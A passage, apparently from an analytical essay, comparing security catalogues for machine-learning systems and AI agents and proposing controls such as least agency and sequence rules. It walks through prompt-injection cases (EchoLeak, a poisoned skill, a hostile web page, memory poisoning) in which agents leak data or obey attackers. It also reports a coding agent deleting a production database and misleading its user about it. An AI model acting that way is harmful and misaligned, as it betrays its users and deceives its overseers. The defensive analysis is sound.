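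Real systems also contain more than a model. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, spam had to pass several layers that mixed machine learning with other techniques. The first layers blocked large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system also did not respond immediately, so a spammer trying to learn from its responses would have to work slowly and with little feedback. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at four leading security conferences, 78 considered only deep learning.

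Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence has value even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. Athalye and colleagues asked for much more, but the two positions are compatible. A mail provider benefits from a filter that stops most of today's spammers, as long as the provider does not assume that the filter will also stop someone who has studied it.

Two later papers agree but add little new evidence about attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examined case studies from ATLAS and other supposedly real attacks. In some, the attackers were academics acting without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to carry out the attack. ATLAS has since addressed part of this criticism with its maturity grades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion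 detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not confirm their finding independently.

The economic argument is persuasive for now. It could weaken quickly if tools reduce the hours of skilled work an attack takes, because the cost of that labor (t · w) is usually the larger part of the total.

### The rows that real cases fill

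A conventional break-in can help an attacker create adversarial examples. Tidjon and Khomh, drawing on ATLAS, describe an exercise in which Microsoft's security staff attacked the company's own Azure machine-learning service. The team first read Microsoft's publications about its models, then used valid accounts to enter the internal network, where it found the training data and the model file. It used these to prepare adversarial examples offline and sent them to the live service through an exposed interface.

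Preparing the adversarial examples was the only step specific to machine learning. The login mattered most, because it gave the model's parameters to an outsider who could otherwise only send inputs. A criminal would have had to steal or buy the account. The 4.1% in the survey of access rights covers only systems whose owners let outsiders have the parameters, so it understates how many systems could face an attacker who has them.

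Attackers can also get in through model files. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Tidjon and Khomh traced critical flaws to pickle in four projects, including the machine-learning library PyTorch. A team that downloads a tampered file could lose control of its computer before running the model. STRIP would not help, because it checks for odd behaviour in a model that is already running.

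The cases and flaws described so far match entries in the tables as follows:

| Problem | Example | Kind of evidence | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or misused login | Azure exercise | Test by the owner | ENISA: poor management of access rights |
| Exposed system | Misconfiguration at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company | Case study in ATLAS | NIST: approved configuration, CM-02 |
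| Vulnerable library | Log4j, a logging tool, in the machine-learning projects Ray and MLflow | Published flaw | NIST: vulnerability scanning, RA-05 |
| Tampered model file | Pickle | Published flaw | AIST: evaluate the pre-trained model, C3.1 |
| Stolen computing time | Intruders who mined cryptocurrency | Survey reply | None in ENISA's table, which leaves infrastructure to other standards |
| False labels | Sabotage by a partner's employees | Survey reply | ENISA: label modification |
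| Manipulated inputs | Job seekers who flooded a recruitment system | Survey reply | Evasion, in most catalogues |

The entries for Log4j and pickle show that a weakness existed, but not that anyone used it against a machine-learning system. A company can deal with the first five problems largely through ordinary security. Only the last two clearly call for measures designed for learned models, and having a second person check a sample might be enough to deal with the false labels.

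*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones in a small database of 32 AI security incidents. Many of the incidents resulted from failure to follow established security and privacy practices. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may help even against direct attacks on a model. These findings support ENISA's decision to include conventional controls in its table and NIST's assumption that an organisation needs the moderate baseline first.

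### Quiet attacks and thin records

One argument for the longer tables is that incident records, like the maturity grades in ATLAS, over-represent attacks that victims notice. Victims may not notice a poisoned model that gives wrong answers only for one company's bids, or the copying of a model through its normal interface, which leaves the original unchanged.

The way databases collect incidents adds to the problem. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections and found that most rely on public sources such as news stories rather than reports from the organisations concerned. Some vendors also give outsiders no way to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no such reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security.

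A small calculation shows how far this can distort the picture. If a attacks take place, victims notice a share d of them and publish a share r of those they notice, then

recorded incidents = a · d · r

Suppose there are 1,000 evasion attacks, of which victims notice half, and 100 poisoning attacks, of which they notice 2%. If they publish a tenth of what they notice, the records will contain 50 cases of evasion and, on average, 0.2 of poisoning. Evasion would then appear in the records 250 times as often as poisoning, although it is only ten times as common.

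Nobody knows the true value of d. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but could not use the answers because they clustered evenly around the middle of the scale. Most of the organisations interviewed in 2020 lacked the means to detect such attacks.

A low number of reported poisoning attacks could mean that they are under-reported or that they are rare, so under-reporting alone cannot justify a large budget for defending against them. Ordinary breaches go unreported too, so correcting every count would not necessarily change which incidents are most common.

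The argument for listing attacks before they occur is stronger. Prompt injection, which ENISA and AIST missed, soon became a real problem. Adding a row takes the publisher little effort, and a designer who reads it may avoid a weakness that would be hard to remove later. Teams waste effort, however, when they treat every row as equally urgent. A table can therefore include attacks that nobody has yet suffered if it marks them as such, so that a mail provider can read about membership inference without adopting a defence against it.

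### Data that would settle the matter

Better reports would help first. Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard form, which they developed from calls with 12 experts and tested on real incidents. It records, among other things:

- the model, its version and its intended use
- the suppliers of its data, parameters and code
- the access the attacker had and what they intended
- the security measures that were in place and failed
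- the harm, and whether other systems could suffer the same attack

The form describes vulnerabilities separately from incidents and links the two, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The European standards institute ETSI chose the proposal in late 2025 as the basis for a reporting standard.

The form also addresses the problem of unchecked coding. Three people used it to tag the same five incidents, and Bieringer and colleagues measured how far their tags overlapped. For two sets of tags A and B, the measure is

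overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The average was 0.71, with most disagreement about the type of harm. ChatGPT reached only about 0.55 against the human coders. Five incidents are a small test, but Huwyler's 133 come with no such check at all.

Some early users found the form bureaucratic, and it asks for details that a company may not know or want to share. Allowing anonymous reports would reduce the reluctance to share. The EU's AI Act will also lead to some reports from companies, because it requires providers of certain general-purpose models to report serious incidents. That requirement usually wouldn't cover a spam filter or a hospital's diagnostic model.

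Even perfect reports of incidents would not give a frequency, because they leave out the systems that had none. Researchers would need to follow a fixed group of N systems for a year and count the attacks, k. They would also need an estimate of d, which they could get by planting harmless test attacks, with the owners' permission, and recording how many the staff found. Then

yearly rate ≈ k / (N · d)

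Suppose the staff of 1,000 systems find two cases of poisoning in a year, and also find 10% of the attacks planted to test them. Dividing two by 10% gives an estimate of 20 cases, or 2% of systems a year. The planted attacks have to resemble real ones, or the detection rate, d, will be wrong.

The same study would make a count of zero informative. If nobody finds a case, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

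3 / (N · d)

With 1,000 systems and d = 0.9, the limit is 0.3% a year, and a company could reasonably give poisoning a low priority. With d = 0.02, the limit is 15%, and the company could learn almost nothing from the lack of reports. If the researchers also recorded which controls each organisation used, the study would provide the comparison needed to evaluate organisational controls such as staff training.

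## AI agents and purchased models

ENISA and AIST wrote their tables mainly for teams that train their own models and use them to classify data or make predictions. Most companies that use AI now buy a model or rent access to one, and cannot control how it is trained. Many also turn the model into an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. They give the agent tools (such as one that sends mail), credentials (passwords and keys for other systems) and memory that lasts between tasks. The early tables have few rows that fit either situation.

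### Who can apply ENISA's 37 controls

Suppose a company builds a mail assistant on a language model that it rents from the developer over the internet. We can sort the controls in ENISA's list by asking two questions about each definition. Can the developer do a useful part of the work it describes without knowing the company's application? Can the company do a useful part without access to the training data or the model's parameters?

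| Who can apply it | Controls |
|---|---|
| Developer only (8) | Clean the training set; add adversarial examples to it; enlarge it; build explainable models; choose a resilient design; use differential privacy; use federated learning; use models to which adversarial examples transfer less easily |
| Deployer only (3) | Assess the chosen model's exposure; analyse the application's risks; monitor indicators of proper functioning |
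| Both, each for its own part (26) | All 11 organisational controls. Technical: check components for flaws; control all data; use reliable sources; protect test environments; meet third-party security requirements; build security into projects. Specific to machine learning: modify inputs; detect adversarial examples; check for poisoning; reduce information about the model; reduce information in its outputs; avoid bias; prepare for the operating environment; maintain security over time; train staff |

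Some placements are debatable. For example, a developer may also monitor its models, but ENISA ties the indicators to the "business case", which the deployer knows best.

The company has a part in 29 of the 37 controls, but it is worse off than this number makes it look. Seven of the eight controls it loses are specific to machine learning, including adversarial training and differential privacy, which have held up best in tests. It also loses defensive distillation, but this matters little. If the company further trains the model on its own data, it can regain a share in four of the eight by cleaning that data, adding to it, including adversarial examples and using differential privacy. These measures cover only its own data, not the data the developer used earlier.

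The shared controls also often give the company only partial protection. It can hide probabilities from its users, but an attacker can rent the same model and test attacks on it. ENISA lists the use of a widely known model as a vulnerability behind evasion, so a company that rents a popular model has that vulnerability. The company also usually can't check the model for poisoning, because STRIP needs class probabilities and an input that contains the trigger, and a rented language model usually returns only text.

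The company can still choose its supplier, filter the assistant's inputs and outputs, monitor its behavior and decide what it may do. The company depends on the developer for all other controls.

### Contracts, documentation and NIST's division of work

ENISA lists a contract with a poorly secured third party as a vulnerability behind two threats, compromised components and failure of the application. Its entry on data disclosure also warns about suppliers, but that warning concerns a supplier that trains a model on the customer's data. With a rented model, data leaves the company whenever someone uses the model, so the contract has to specify how long the developer keeps that data and whether the developer may train on it.

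For each of the eight controls that only the developer can apply, the company can ask what the developer does, and how and when it tested the measure. It should also ask for notice before the developer changes the model, because a change can invalidate the company's own tests. Based on ENISA's control on documentation, it can also ask for a record of the assumptions behind the model's intended use. For example, a company that lets the model read mail from strangers needs to know if the developer assumed that only employees would write to the model.

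NIST plans one overlay for AI developers and the others for organisations that use AI. The developers' overlay would link SP 800-53 to NIST's guidance on developing large models securely and managing their misuse. A buyer could then ask for evidence by control number instead of writing its own questionnaire. Until NIST finishes these overlays, each buyer has to negotiate its own list, and a small firm renting a model from a very large one may be unable to.

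A promise of compensation also has limits. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They argue that dependence on a few large models is the clearest new problem for insurers, because one upstream failure can cause losses at many customers at once.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the total will be around €10 million in most years. If all 1,000 rent one model that fails once in a century, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a developer that could pay €10 million every year may go bankrupt over a bill for €1 billion.

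### Prompt injection

A customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund limit is attempting a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in material that the model reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or a file. In that case, the user is honest and may be the victim.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, is the best-known indirect case. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by a leader of OWASP's work on agents, describes a variant in which an attacker sends someone a message with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the conversation, it instead sends earlier mail and attachments to the attacker. The recipient never clicks on anything suspicious, and Copilot breaks no access rule because it works with the recipient's own permissions.

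The weakness comes from how a language model receives its input. If s is the operator's instructions, u the user's request and d the material to work on, the model computes

h(s + u + d; θ)

where + means joining the texts into one. Programmers faced a similar problem with databases, where an attacker could type a command into a field meant for a name. They solved it by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no equally firm boundary. Developers can mark where d begins and train the model not to obey it, but that only makes obedience less likely.

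Copilot reads the words in the message correctly but follows instructions from someone who isn't entitled to give them. This differs from evasion, which ENISA compares to an optical illusion, although in both cases the attacker supplies a hostile input. Robust accuracy is of little use here because it assumes a limit on the size of the change, and this attacker can write the whole message.

Prompt injection doesn't fit under poisoning either. A poisoned model has bad parameters θ, while an injected instruction works even on a model with flawless training data and stops working once the message is gone. ENISA defines poisoning as altering "data or model" to steer an algorithm's behaviour, which could be stretched to cover a hostile email. But the controls in that row would still be wrong, because they mostly clean training data, protect access to components or test the finished model. A company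 that files prompt injection there might buy a better dataset and leave its assistant as exposed as before.

### Tools, credentials and memory

Prompt injection is often only the first step of an attack, and the damage depends on what the agent can do. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples of tool misuse, an agent has a tool for deleting old records. A crafted request leads it to treat current records as old, delete them and mail the details to an outsider. Every step uses a legitimate tool with valid permissions. ATLAS lists separate techniques for destroying data and sending it out through an agent's tools.

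Agents also hold credentials for other systems. ATLAS distinguishes credentials taken from an agent's configuration from those the agent finds through its tools, for instance in a shared folder. OWASP adds that one agent can inherit credentials from another. A coding assistant may pass a powerful key to a less trusted agent along with a task, and anyone who can instruct the second agent can then use the key. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy, because it misuses authority on someone else's behalf.

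An attack that puts false information into an agent's memory can still distort the agent's work weeks later. This is the agent attack most similar to poisoning, but it changes stored text instead of θ, so the owner can delete the false information without retraining the model. Sotiropoulos observes that companies increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of further training, which moves the risks of training into daily operation. A company that rents its model is therefore still exposed to poisoning, though it can read what its agent has stored.

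### OWASP's Top 10 for agents

OWASP's list, published in December 2025, has an entry for each of these problems. The examples below come from Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's introduction to the list, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025).

| Entry | Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Someone redirects the agent to their own goal | EchoLeak |
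| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains or inherits too much authority | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent is unsafe | GitHub tool server |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information steers later work | Gemini's memory |
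| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve what a persuasive agent proposes | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

The list is based on expert judgement informed by incidents. OWASP (2025) reports more than a year of work and input from over 100 contributors, followed by review by a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The contributors also built on OWASP's February 2025 taxonomy of threats to agents.

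Sotiropoulos and his co-authors name no case for four of the ten risks, although they say that "these are not theoretical risks". Sotiropoulos's talk illustrates those four with general scenarios. In one, a security agent raises a false alarm and other agents shut down the network in response. This could easily happen, but a scenario is weaker evidence than a named incident.

The Replit case is unusual for a security catalogue because it had no attacker. According to Sotiropoulos, a coding agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Including such failures makes sense for agents because a limit on deleting databases would help against both attacks and mistakes.

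Zenity helped MITRE write many of ATLAS's agent techniques. One example it gives from the first update of 2026 is AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an agent that browses for its user into clicking or copying something harmful. Zenity's technology chief also sat on OWASP's review board with Vassilev, who worked on NIST's attack taxonomy. As with ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft, these catalogues share contributors, so their agreement is only partly independent.

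### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's files, accounts and messages without constant supervision. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of four cases from the previous two weeks or so:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read credentials for connected services and took over the environment in which an agent ran.
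- Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on with hidden instructions, in a public registry. It recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, helped by flaws that made it look trustworthy.
- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and give an attacker control of the computer. This flaw has a number, CVE-2026-25253.
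- In HiddenLayer's exercise with a hostile web page, the injected instructions became a lasting part of the agent's prompts, and the agent then took further orders from a remote server.

MITRE broke each case into ATLAS techniques, drew them as a graph of attack paths and looked for recurring steps. It wanted to find the "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration came up most often. MITRE also identified seven new techniques.

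Four cases are too few to establish what is likely, especially since researchers carried out all of them. MITRE also uses a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, but the maturity grades do not measure likelihood.

The most useful part is a table with a column for vulnerabilities, which ATLAS itself lacks. The column records, for example, that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, with no trust level or expiry date. An owner can check this by inspecting the memory, but cannot check AIST's "lack of a process" entries in this way. MITRE could be this specific because it was examining one product, so the column would need new work for another agent.

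The mitigation cell reads "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques, including changing the agent's configuration, which was among the most common steps. Saying so is more honest than filling the cell with a general control, as ENISA did for sponge examples.

### MCP-38

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting language models to tools and data. Each tool comes with a plain-language description that the model relies on to decide when to use it. Whoever writes the description can therefore influence an agent without changing any code.

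In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 threats to systems that use the protocol. They first asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust in each part of the protocol. They then compared the candidate threats with OWASP's two Top 10 lists, ATT&CK and academic work, and removed any candidates without documented evidence that the attack works. They grouped the rest by the kind of remedy needed.

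MCP-38 starts from the protocol, much as AIST starts from assets, and this can reveal weaknesses that nobody has described. But the third step removes these, because it keeps a threat only if someone has already carried it out, at least in a laboratory. MCP-38 is therefore more useful for organising known attacks than for predicting new ones.

Shen and colleagues rate how well existing frameworks cover MCP. They rate coverage as partial in both OWASP lists, indirect in ATT&CK, and absent in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They do not rate ATLAS, which is much closer to the subject than its parent framework, ATT&CK, and already had techniques for agents.

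Shen and colleagues' own mapping also weakens their claim to cover new ground. It places all 38 threats under at least one entry in OWASP's Top 10 for agents. Even the three that they describe as having no OWASP counterpart appear under supply chain, including the "rug pull", in which a tool's owner changes its behaviour after the user has approved it.

The extra detail in MCP-38 is still valuable because OWASP's single supply-chain entry corresponds to ten MCP-38 threats, which need different defences. A digital signature can reveal that a tool has changed since approval, but it does not stop a user from choosing a malicious tool with almost the same name as a trusted one.

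Shen and colleagues also checked five security products against the list. They report that the products together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but the entries in their table add up to only ten different threats. None of the products covers indirect prompt injection.

### Least privilege, separation and human approval

These catalogues mostly recommend controls outside the model. MITRE's OpenClaw table lists ten mitigations, and nine limit access, separate components, protect memory, keep logs or require approval. The tenth, "guardrails", filters what goes into and out of the model. None of the ten involves retraining the model, so a company that rents its model can apply nearly all of them.

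A recommendation is not a test, but the four OpenClaw cases allow a rough one on paper:

| Case | Would a model that resists injection have helped? | Ordinary control that should break the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Open control panels | Hardly, because the credentials were in a readable file | Require a login |
| Poisoned skill | Possibly | Vet add-ons and give them few permissions |
| One-click takeover | No, the link changed the settings directly | Keep settings out of reach of web pages |
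| Hostile web page | Possibly | Block powerful tools after the agent reads untrusted text |

An ordinary control would apply in all four cases, while a better model might have helped in two. However, adaptive attacks have defeated most published defences against prompt injection, which supports OWASP's advice, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to limit what the model can reach. A firmer comparison would require attacking the same agent repeatedly with each control switched on in turn.

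Least privilege needs some adjustment for agents. In the EchoLeak case, the user was allowed to read the mail, so limiting Copilot to the user's permissions would not have helped. OWASP proposes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. For example, a mail assistant could be allowed to read the whole inbox but write only drafts.

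Separation means not giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Such an agent can leak the data if it follows malicious instructions in the content, and removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of leak. Leung and colleagues conclude that this risk calls for controls before insurance.

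A company can split the work so that one agent reads strangers' mail and another handles private files. If the first agent passes free text to the second, it may also pass on an attacker's instructions. Passing only fixed fields, such as a date, an amount and a category, is safer but rules out tasks that depend on the full text.

Human approval is the weakest of the three when a company requires it for every action. MCP-38 has entries for misleading approval requests and for people who approve without reading because they get so many requests. Someone who receives 100 requests a day and reads five of them properly will miss a hostile one 95% of the time. If the agent asks only before five irreversible actions, the same person can read them all. MITRE's table recommends this narrower use of approval, for actions that collect, send out or destroy data.

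All these limits must be kept where the agent cannot change them. The one-click attack on OpenClaw first switched off the request for confirmation and then did its harm. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend the project's guidance to enforcing limits while an agent runs.

### Rows and chains of actions

The simplest response to agents is to add rows to the tables, and there is a good case for this because naming an attack lets people report it, search for it and test against it. ATLAS can now add a row within weeks. Some rows even describe chains. MCP-38 has an entry for individually harmless tools that can be combined to steal data, and Leung and colleagues include the lethal trifecta as one of their 55 threats.

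An argument against using these tables for agents is that each row covers one threat and its controls, while an agent's risk often comes from the order of its actions. In the GitHub case, an assistant read a malicious file in a public repository and then used a second tool to send out data from private ones. Reading a file is harmless, and so is using the second tool for its proper purpose. A reviewer who checked each tool separately could mark both as meeting "least privilege" and miss the risk of using them together.

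Nobody can list every sequence of tools either. An agent with 20 tools has 20 · 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different tools and 6,840 ordered triples, and each new tool adds more.

A rule about the whole sequence avoids the list. Suppose the company labels each tool U if it brings in untrusted text, P if it reads private data and E if it sends anything outside. A program outside the model keeps the set H of labels the agent has used so far in a task, and

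blocks any tool labelled E once H contains both U and P

This one rule covers all 6,840 triples and any longer chain. It could go into a table, with the trifecta as the vulnerability and the rule as the control. But the company can fill in the labels only by tracing what flows through its own system. New rows are therefore useful as a vocabulary but do not replace a diagram of the system. MITRE drew an attack graph for the same reason, and OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams and invites readers to propose attack chains.

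Under this rule, a mail assistant that reads strangers' messages in a private inbox triggers both U and P, so it could never send a reply without approval. The rule also needs a second version for destructive tools, which can do damage without sending anything out. It fails if the agent's memory does not record where each item came from, because a saved hostile instruction would later look like the company's own notes, and H would not contain U.
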